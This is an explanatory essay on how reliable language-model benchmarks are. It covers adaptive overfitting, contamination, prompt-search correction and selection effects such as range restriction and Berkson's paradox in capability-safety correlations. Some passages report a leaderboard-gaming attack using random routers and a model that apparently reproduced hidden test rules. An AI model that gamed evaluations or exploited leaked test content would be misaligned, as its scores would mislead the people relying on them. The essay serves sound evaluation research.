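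Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Their statistical model gives each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty, both measured on the scale of a normal distribution. On this scale, the newer model's accuracy fell by about 0.45 standard deviations, from 2.14 above the midpoint (98.4%) to 1.70 (95.5%). The older model's fall from 88.5% to 77.5% is also about 0.45. The same increase in difficulty therefore explains both drops, with no sign of extra overfitting in the newer model.

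Small differences in how people choose the images can change accuracy on a new test. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all correctly labelled. When they used the images that most workers had picked as examples of their category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original test's mix of clear and less clear images as closely as possible, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original. They couldn't rule out that reuse of the original test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

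Kaggle avoids this uncertainty by randomly dividing each competition's test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,000 submissions. The public and private scores nearly always matched well. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, the typical gap was at most about one point.

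The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or parts that weren't truly random samples. One public test set had only 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, whereas SWE-bench Verified has 500. Their statistical tests also found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among top submissions, so there was probably mild overfitting.

Deliberate tuning to the leaderboard can still backfire. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one.

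### Why the rankings survived

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test items.

Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Because chance affects similar models' scores in similar ways, they calculate that the same test set can reliably evaluate about four times as many models as the standard bound allows. Recht and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered more.

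Neither explanation applies automatically to language models. Their leaderboards often publish separate scores for many tasks, and different weightings of those scores can produce different winners. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because many more submissions can set a record under some weighting. In the worst case, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √k needed for unrestricted adaptive testing.

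Allouah and Duchi tested an attack on leaderboards using saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attack submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models, and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed an average score only if it set a new record, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of any router that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The results show that benchmarks with many scores are vulnerable, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the problem.

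### Test items in the training data

A more direct problem for language models is contamination, where a model has trained on the test items and can recall the answers. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. Kaggle competitors never saw the hidden answers, so the Kaggle results don't show that language models' scores are free of contamination.

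Contamination dates back to at least 2020, when the developers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). But a model doesn't necessarily remember an item it was trained on, so such counts don't measure how much contamination raised the scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested whether four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants, could recite benchmark items. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked if the model went on to produce it word for word, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's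 model recited 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted scores don't measure true ability, though. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 4%, and it could surely solve some of those problems without having seen them. The method can also err in the other direction, because it misses any item that a model remembers but doesn't recite exactly.

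The evidence for finished models is less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a test that uses slightly changed versions of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were, so overfitting may not explain all of either drop. Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek, although its lead shrank from 8 percentage points to 5.5.

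Other results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen hidden test content. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, checks their work with tests that they can't see. In one task, agents must write a harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden test. An automatic judge found hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these rules could be good guesses, since the usual vocal ranges are in music textbooks, but guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models.

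Contamination threatens rankings more than the reuse of ImageNet did because it can affect competing models very unequally. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores don't necessarily reorder a leaderboard, but the four base models lost between 1.3 and 16.6 points, a spread far wider than the gaps between their original scores.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, propose measuring score inflation with new questions. Every six months, their system ArxivRoll creates a private test from recent scientific papers, with tasks such as putting shuffled sentences back in order. For each subject, it divides the difference between a model's public and private scores by their average. A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 60% on the private one gets 20/70, or 0.29. But sorting sentences is a different task from answering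 the public questions, so a positive result may only mean that the private test is harder. The measure is more useful for comparing models that took the same two tests.

### Correcting the score of a tuned system

Developers also use benchmarks to search for the best prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a correction for such searches in May. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended and left a shortlist of prompts:

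1. Take a set of test items that the search did not use, and randomly split it in two.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat this with ten random splits and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of items grows. It assumes that the shortlist is fixed, that the weights change smoothly with the scores, and that the test items are independent of the search. SIREN therefore can't make a score reliable if the search has already used all the items.

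Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. SIREN also correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score.

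The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used, a prompt that scores ten percentage points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. A developer would normally use the best prompt, and part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is that prompt's real advantage over the average.

Another of their baselines gives a better idea of how much luck was involved. It picks the single best prompt on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same items were used for both picking and scoring. Using the same items for both therefore probably overstated scores by less than a point in this experiment.

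### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the model using one set of items and report its score on another set that played no part in its development. The developer may still choose the wrong model by chance, but the reported score will not be biased upwards, no matter how many attempts the developer made.

Using separate tasks to choose a model and to score it makes both the choice and the score less precise. If a developer splits 500 tasks in half, the standard error for a model that solves 80% of them rises from 1.8 points to 2.5. Averaging over many splits helps, but Cawley and Talbot's version requires repeating the whole selection process for each split. That is practical for a small classifier or a search over prompts, but rarely for training a large language model.

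The second set of questions also has to be one that models haven't been trained on or tuned to. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, keeps its test items private and publishes only examples. This protects against contamination, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce, and developers who submit many versions can still adapt to the scores. Liang and colleagues use each set of questions for one round of testing and then publish it, so others can check the results, but each round needs new questions.

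New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. GSM1k, a 2024 counterpart to GSM8K with new questions, was carefully matched to the original in difficulty. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) recounts that some model families still did worse on it, a sign of overfitting. Without such matching, a new model's score on the new questions can't be compared with an old model's score on last year's. Comparing them requires running both models on the new set, and the old model may no longer be available.

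## Why do capability and safety look less related among the top models?

If capability and safety scores correlate at 0.70 across a large pool of models, a researcher who can study only the most capable tenth should expect a correlation of about 0.37, even if every score is perfectly accurate. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because the remaining models differ too little in capability for those differences to explain much of the variation in safety.

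Colleges create the same effect when they admit students by test score. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66 across the whole group but at only 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT.

### The selection formula

Let x be a model's capability score, y its safety score and z the score used for selection. The selection score can be x itself or something else, such as the model's popularity. After rescaling, each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the candidate pool, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is also 1. The three correlations in the pool are r(xy), r(xz) and r(yz).

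If selection removes a share k of z's variance, the correlation between x and y in the selected set is

r′(xy) = (r(xy) − k·r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − k·r(xz)²)(1 − k·r(yz)²)).

To derive this, split x and y into a part that z predicts and a remainder:

x = r(xz)·z + remainder of x
y = r(yz)·z + remainder of y

1. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their means. With standard deviations of 1, the covariance of x and y in the pool equals r(xy). The predicted parts contribute r(xz)·r(yz) to it, so the remainders contribute r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz).
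2. Selection reduces the variance of z from 1 to 1 − k. The predicted parts now contribute only (1 − k)·r(xz)·r(yz), while the remainders contribute as much as before. The sum is r(xy) − k·r(xz)·r(yz), the top of the fraction.
3. The variance of x has two parts as well, r(xz)² from z and 1 − r(xz)² from the remainder. Selection multiplies the first part by 1 − k, so the total falls to 1 − k·r(xz)². The variance of y falls to 1 − k·r(yz)² in the same way.
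4. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives the formula.

The derivation requires that the averages of x and y change linearly with z, and that the spread of the remainders and the relationship between them are the same at every value of z. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution.

Karl Pearson worked out this mathematics in 1903, and psychologists later adopted it to study hiring. They usually know the correlation among the people an employer hired and want to estimate it among all applicants, so they use the formula in reverse. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) sets out the versions they use.

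If both standard deviations of z are known, k is one minus the square of their ratio. Among the people with more than 1,200 SAT points, the standard deviation of SAT scores was 0.51 times that of the whole group, so k was 1 − 0.51², or 0.74. If only the fraction kept is known, call it p, and z is normally distributed, then

k = λ(λ − c).

Here c is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, and λ is the average z of the models above it, which equals φ(c)/p, where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. For the top tenth, c is 1.28 and λ is 1.76. This gives k = 0.83, so the selection removes 83% of the variance.

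### Keeping the most capable models

When people choose models by capability itself, which is called direct selection, z and x are the same score. Then r(xz) is 1, r(yz) equals r(xy), and the formula simplifies to

r′ = r·√(1 − k) / √(1 − k·r²).

If the correlation between capability and safety is 0.70 across the whole pool, the correlation among the top tenth of models is 0.70 × 0.41 / 0.77, or 0.37. The table gives results for other cases, assuming capability scores are normally distributed.

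| Share of models kept | k | Pool correlation 0.90 | Pool correlation 0.70 | Pool correlation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Top quarter | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Top tenth | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Top hundredth | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Much of the drop in correlation comes from mild selection. Dropping the weaker half of the pool lowers a correlation of 0.70 to 0.51, whereas narrowing the pool from the top tenth to the top hundredth only lowers it from 0.37 to 0.29.

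For the admissions data, with a full-group correlation of 0.66 and k = 0.74, the formula gives a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43. Requiring a high score on both tests, as a buyer might do with capability and safety, lowers the correlation further. Among people who also scored above 29 on the ACT, it was only 0.25.

Selecting on a third variable can have a weaker effect. Suppose buyers keep the most popular tenth of models, and popularity correlates at 0.8 with capability and 0.5 with safety. The correlation between capability and safety then falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

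Selecting directly on capability can bring a positive correlation close to zero but can't make it negative, because the simplified formula multiplies r by a positive number. In the general formula, the correlation becomes negative if k·r(xz)·r(yz) is larger than r(xy), which can happen, for instance, when people select on a composite of the two scores.

### The slope doesn't change

A correlation of 0.37 among the top models doesn't imply that capability matters less to the safety score there, and the regression slope shows why. Suppose that in the pool, capability has a standard deviation of 15 points and safety 10, with a correlation of 0.70.

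| | Whole pool | Top tenth by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of capability | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| Standard deviation of safety | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Share of safety variance that capability explains | 49% | 14% |
| Slope of safety on capability | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Scatter around the line | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of capability. Direct selection multiplies both the covariance and the variance by 1 − k, so the slope stays the same. The scatter around the line, which is the standard deviation of safety among equally capable models, also stays the same because we assumed it is the same at every level of capability.

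Among the top models, as in the whole pool, a model that is ten points more capable scores 4.7 points higher on safety, on average. But two top models are less often that far apart. If a buyer's finalists are within three points of each other in capability, that difference predicts a safety gap of at most 1.4 points, compared with a scatter of 7.1. The buyer would therefore learn very little from capability scores about which finalist is safer.

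This applies only to the slope for predicting safety from capability. The slope for predicting capability from safety falls from 1.05 in the pool to 0.30 in the top tenth. Selection on a third variable can change either slope, but the slope for predicting safety from capability does not change if the third variable is related to safety only through capability.

In a small group of top models, the estimated slope can still be far from the true one. Its standard error is the scatter divided by the standard deviation of capability and by √(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This standard error is 0.09 for 30 models from the whole pool and 0.21 for 30 from the top tenth. For the top three of the invented models A to H it is about 0.7, which is too large to distinguish their slope of −0.33 from the full pool's 0.55.

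### Noise and ceilings

If 0.70 is the correlation between two sets of published scores, it already includes the effect of noise. If it is the correlation between the models' true levels, noise in the scores weakens it further, especially at the top. For example, if noise accounts for 10% of the variance in the pool's capability scores, it lowers the correlation in the pool only from 0.70 to 0.66. Among the top tenth by true capability, the models differ much less but the noise is the same, so noise accounts for 40% of the variance and lowers the correlation from 0.37 to 0.29.

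Even scores from two separate tests on the same benchmark may be less correlated among the top models. If they correlate at 0.90 across the pool, they will correlate at only 0.65 among the models in the top tenth on the first test.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026 and found that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. That is less than the standard error of a single score, about 1.8 points, so these differences could be pure noise. The same five models differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

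In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common benchmark saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They measure saturation by dividing the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated by this measure, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

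That share depends on an unusual way of calculating the noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. A test with 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100, which makes its standard error ten times larger. When they used the actual number of items, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more dependable than the figure of nearly half.

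Scores also bunch together when models approach a benchmark's maximum. On the skill scale that Recht and colleagues used for image classifiers, an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations raises a score of 50% to 58%. On a test with 500 items, that gain is about 3.5 times the standard error of one score. The same advantage raises a score of 98% to only 98.8%, a gain of about 1.3 standard errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that all the models scored between 90% and 95% in the chat category of a benchmark for reward models, which grade other models' answers. These scores had relatively low correlations with other benchmarks.

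Unlike range restriction, a ceiling bends the relation between the scores, so we can no longer assume it is linear. If the safety benchmark has a ceiling, extra capability can't raise the safety score much further, and the slope itself flattens at the top. If the capability benchmark has the ceiling, a small difference in its score can reflect a large difference in ability, so the slope may become steeper but harder to detect through the noise. We can't conclude from either case that safety itself has stopped improving with capability.

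Adding strong models to a panel can lower a correlation, although widening the range of models would normally raise it. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific ideas, gives each model a static score and a gain. It reports that the two correlated at 0.70 across 28 open-weight models. Adding 30 closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the correlation to 0.31, and adding five leading models from 2026 reduced it to 0.18. A ceiling would explain this, but the added models also came from different companies, which could matter.

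Some benchmarks spread the same models' scores much further apart than others do. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 49% to 87% on MATH-500 and from 0% to 62% on the harder OmniMath. Qian and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect on MATH-500. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 models judged other models' answers. Their agreement with the reference judgements spanned 13.5 points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the first and 19th on the second. This is partly because the two benchmarks test different things, but a small change in score can also move a model many places when scores are as close as they were on the first.

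### Agreement between benchmarks

The effect of model choice is easiest to study with pairs of capability benchmarks, since many models have scores on both. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024, and released BenchBench, a software package for such comparisons. They mostly used Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In their data, the Kendall correlation was typically about 0.2 lower than the Pearson correlation.

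Across 20 randomly chosen models, Arena's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.87 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Agreement was lower among Arena's top models. To check whether the smaller number of models alone explained this, Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with equally large sets of models ranked next to each other. Agreement was lower for the neighbouring models, and the difference was greatest for small sets.

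They also divided the models into three tiers. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, less than 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. Range restriction can explain why agreement was lowest in the middle. In a normal distribution, most models are close to the average, so the middle third covers a narrower range of scores than the top third. If the correlation across the whole pool is 0.70, the selection formula gives 0.46 for the top third and only 0.23 for the middle third. The formula gives the same result for the bottom third as for the top, but Perlitz and colleagues found that the bottom models' scores were more spread out, which would raise the correlation there.

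Perlitz and colleagues point out that benchmarks may agree poorly because they measure different abilities or because they are too noisy to separate the models. Their data can't distinguish these causes, because they took each benchmark's scores as given. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality, and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow ranges.

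### Models from 2025 and 2026

Benchmark scores are still highly correlated across a wide range of models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, using models released as late as 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, across 96 combinations of model and effort setting. Every pair was positively correlated.

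Both sources warn that this partly reflects progress over time. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. The main dimension accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date predicted about half of the differences between models on it. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the share fell to 59.6%. The confidence interval for this drop included zero, so its size is very uncertain.

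Differences in model size also make benchmark scores look more related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that the average correlation between benchmark subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicted. Buyers usually compare recent models of similar size, so correlations across a whole leaderboard overstate how well one score predicts another among the models they are considering.

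Across Amin's 34 models, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores correlate at 0.72. Amin describes the relation as robust because it stayed at 0.65 or higher in several subsets, but the subset limited to higher SWE-bench scores left out only two models. The table below uses a stricter cutoff to separate the top models among the 21 from seven of the ten companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba). Before the cutoff, the correlation among these 21 is almost the same as among all 34.

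| | All 21 models | The 13 above 70% on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of SWE-bench scores | 17.6 | 3.2 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Slope of GPQA on SWE-bench | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Scatter around the line | 9.5 | 6.7 |

The correlation falls by about half, but the slope doesn't fall. For such a narrow range of SWE-bench scores, the formula gives a correlation of 0.18, lower than the observed 0.37, but 13 models are too few to distinguish the two. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation with 15 models at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The slope among the 13 models is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.6. Most of the scores come from the developers' own reports, and developers don't all test their models the same way.

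### Where the formula falls short

Sometimes correlations really do differ between weak and strong models, contrary to the assumption of constant scatter. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) ranked the 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score, split them into groups of 500, and estimated how many independent things the leaderboard's six benchmarks measured in each group. The estimate would be one if all six scores rose and fell together, and six if they were unrelated and varied equally.

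It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The benchmarks were therefore most closely related in the upper middle, whereas in Perlitz and colleagues' data agreement was lowest in the middle tier. The weakest models may have been guessing on some benchmarks, which would make their scores mostly noise. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models differ because their developers emphasised different skills, such as reasoning or following instructions. If so, the looser relation at the top is partly real rather than entirely a result of the narrow range of scores.

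As a check for ceilings, rescaling the scores within each group so that all six benchmarks had the same spread made the overall decline even clearer. This rules out a simple shrinking of the scores as the explanation, but it doesn't undo range restriction, since groups with equal numbers of models can cover different ranges of ability. A similar trend on SWE-bench Verified was partly due to a ceiling, and it disappeared when the analysis included only the 70 tasks on which the variation between models had stayed roughly constant.

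One of Sha and Zhao's results can't come from direct selection on a single score. Across the whole leaderboard, scores on MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlate at about 0.5. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference largely to the mix of model sizes in the subset. But the correlation was still −0.63 after they controlled for size, so they also suspect differences in training or in how models came to be included.

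## When does selection create a trade-off that is not there?

Selection can make two traits, such as capability and safety, look opposed when they are unrelated or even positively related in the candidate pool. Choosing on capability alone can weaken a correlation but can't create one, except by chance. A false trade-off can appear only if safety, or something related to it, also affects the choice.

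This effect, Berkson's paradox, takes its name from Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using the example of hospital patients.

### Berkson's patients

Berkson's example concerned diabetes and gallbladder disease, either of which can put a person in hospital. Suppose each disease affects 10% of a population of 100,000, independently of the other. The hospital admits 4% of people who have neither, and each disease adds 12 percentage points to that rate.

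| | People | Admission rate | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 28% | 280 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 16% | 1,440 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 9,000 | 16% | 1,440 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 4% | 3,240 |

In the population, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 16% of patients with diabetes have it, compared with 31% of patients without diabetes. The rate is higher among patients without diabetes because they must be in the hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A doctor who studied only patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

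Statisticians call admission a collider here because it is a common effect of the two diseases. Looking only at patients holds the collider fixed, which creates an association between its causes. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that large health studies have the same problem when some kinds of people are less likely to join or more likely to drop out. With AI models, selection is the collider if capability and safety both affect it.

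The false association isn't always negative. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive a simple rule for two yes-or-no traits that are independent in the population. Among the selected cases, the odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association and below 1 when the association is negative, is

(selection rate with both traits × rate with neither) / (rate with only one trait × rate with only the other).

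For the hospital, this is (0.28 × 0.04) / (0.16 × 0.16), or 0.44. There would be no bias if the two diseases' effects on admission multiplied. Each disease alone quadruples the admission rate, so having both would need to increase it 16-fold, to 64%. If the rate for people with both were above 64%, the diseases would appear positively correlated.

Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* gives a real example from a 1979 study by David Sackett of respiratory disease and disorders of movement. In random samples of the general population, the odds ratio was 1.06, so the two were practically unrelated. Among people who had been in hospital in the previous six months, it was 4.06, because people with both disorders were especially likely to be hospitalized.

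Nguyen and colleagues find that the bias tends to be negative when both traits raise or both lower the chance of selection, and positive when one raises it and the other lowers it. This rule guarantees the expected sign in at least one of the two groups, the selected cases or the rejected ones, but not necessarily in both. In David Sackett's data, both disorders made hospitalization more likely, yet the bias was positive.

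### Choosing by the sum of two scores

A buyer who wants a model that is both capable and safe might add the two scores and keep the models with the highest totals. With this composite score, a model that scores low on one trait can reach the top only if it scores very high on the other.

The selection formula gives the size of the effect. Let x and y be capability and safety, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the pool, and let r be their correlation. Their sum z has a variance of 2 + 2r and a covariance of 1 + r with each score. Each score therefore correlates with the sum at

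(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2).

Putting this into the formula gives the correlation in the selected set:

r′ = (r − k(1 + r)/2) / (1 − k(1 + r)/2),

where k is the share of the sum's variance that selection removes. For the top tenth, k is 0.83. If capability and safety are unrelated, the result is −0.415 / 0.585, or −0.71. A true correlation of +0.30 becomes −0.52. The table shows other cases, assuming normally distributed scores.

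| Share kept, by sum of scores | Pool correlation 0 | Pool correlation 0.30 | Pool correlation 0.50 | Pool correlation 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | −0.47 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Top quarter | −0.61 | −0.38 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Top tenth | −0.71 | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Top hundredth | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.55 | −0.29 |

The correlation among the selected models turns negative once k exceeds 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation in the full pool. When r is 0.70, this takes very strict selection, but when r is 0.30, keeping the better half of the pool is enough.

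Selecting models on an equal-weight sum of capability and safety changes both the correlation between them and the slope for predicting safety from capability, whereas selecting on capability alone leaves the slope unchanged. When both scores are measured in standard deviations, selecting on the sum reduces their variances equally, so the slope equals the correlation. If the two traits are unrelated among all models, both the slope and the correlation fall from 0 to −0.71 among the top tenth.

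The buyer does face a trade-off among these finalists, since the more capable ones are on average less safe. But this does not show that making a model more capable makes it less safe, or that a law requiring safer models would make them less capable, because the two traits are unrelated in the pool. The finalists also average about 1.2 standard deviations above the pool on both capability and safety.

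Selection can create a trade-off even when safety counts for less than capability. If the two traits are unrelated overall and capability counts three times as much, they correlate at −0.52 in the top tenth. If capability counts ten times as much, the correlation is −0.20. A buyer can also weight the traits unequally by accident, because adding raw scores gives more influence to whichever score varies more. Among the eight invented models A to H, capability varied more than safety, so a plain sum would give capability more weight.

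A high composite rank can hide a weak score on one benchmark. Sha and Zhao found that the overall leader on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked only 441st out of 4,576 models on MATH.

### Composites and separate minimums

Psychologists encountered this problem when studying hiring and admissions tests. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Paul Sackett (not the David Sackett of the hospital study), Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 people with scores on four tests. Tests A, B and C correlated with one another at 0.50, and D was unrelated to all three. The researchers selected half of the people in different ways and measured how the correlation between A and B changed.

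They also tried to recover the original correlation with the usual correction, which compares the spread of A before and after selection and assumes that the employer chose people by their scores on A alone.

| How they chose half of the people | Correlation between A and B | After the usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| A + C | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| A + D | 0.41 | 0.46 |
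| A + B | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| A + B + D | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Minimum score on A, then on B | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Selecting on A + B nearly eliminated the tests' original correlation of 0.50, and the usual correction barely changed the result. A researcher who didn't know how the employer chose would conclude that the two tests measured almost unrelated things. When Sackett and colleagues started with two unrelated tests and selected on their sum, the correlation fell from 0 to −0.47, as the selection formula predicts. For the tests that started at 0.50, unequal weights lowered the correlation less, to 0.13 with selection on 3A + B and 0.25 with selection on 10A + B.

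Separate minimums had a much milder effect. In that simulation, Sackett and colleagues first removed the lowest quarter of people on A and then the lowest third of the rest on B, so a high score on B couldn't make up for failing on A. Half of the people remained, as before, but the correlation fell only to 0.35.

If two traits are independent, requiring models to meet a separate minimum on each creates no correlation between them. The chance of passing both is the product of the chances of passing each, the condition under which Nguyen and colleagues' rule gives no bias. If the traits are positively correlated and normally distributed, separate minimums can weaken the correlation but never make it negative. This kind of false trade-off therefore requires a rule that lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in the other, not just one that considers both.

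Sackett and colleagues also give a real example from medical and dental schools in Belgium. Among 1,787 students who had passed the admission tests, scores in science knowledge and general cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, which was surprising because such tests are usually strongly related. But these students were the roughly 30% of applicants who had passed, and the schools had chosen them by a composite that included both tests, a test of judgement in social situations and a writing exercise.

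The researchers had the composite scores, so they could correct for the actual selection, which raised the correlation to 0.46. Correcting for selection on one test gave 0.16. We can check the 0.46 by running the selection formula forwards. The composite's standard deviation was 4.76 among all applicants and 2.51 among those admitted, so k is 0.72. The two tests' corrected correlations with the composite were 0.88 and 0.61. Using these figures, the formula turns 0.46 back into 0.13.

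A smaller version of the effect appears across many employers. Sackett and colleagues collected published correlations between ability tests and job interviews. The average correlation was 0.19 in 40 studies where the employer had used at most one of the two to choose people, and 0.13 in 22 studies where the employer had used both, or might have. The studies differed in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

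### When voters dislike refusals

If the selection score rises with capability and falls with safety, the bias changes direction. Safety's correlation with the score is then negative, so the term subtracted in the formula becomes positive when the signs are combined, and selection raises the correlation between capability and safety. Among the top tenth of models by capability minus safety, the two traits correlate at +0.71 even if they are unrelated across all models. A real trade-off, with a correlation of −0.30, appears as a correlation of +0.52.

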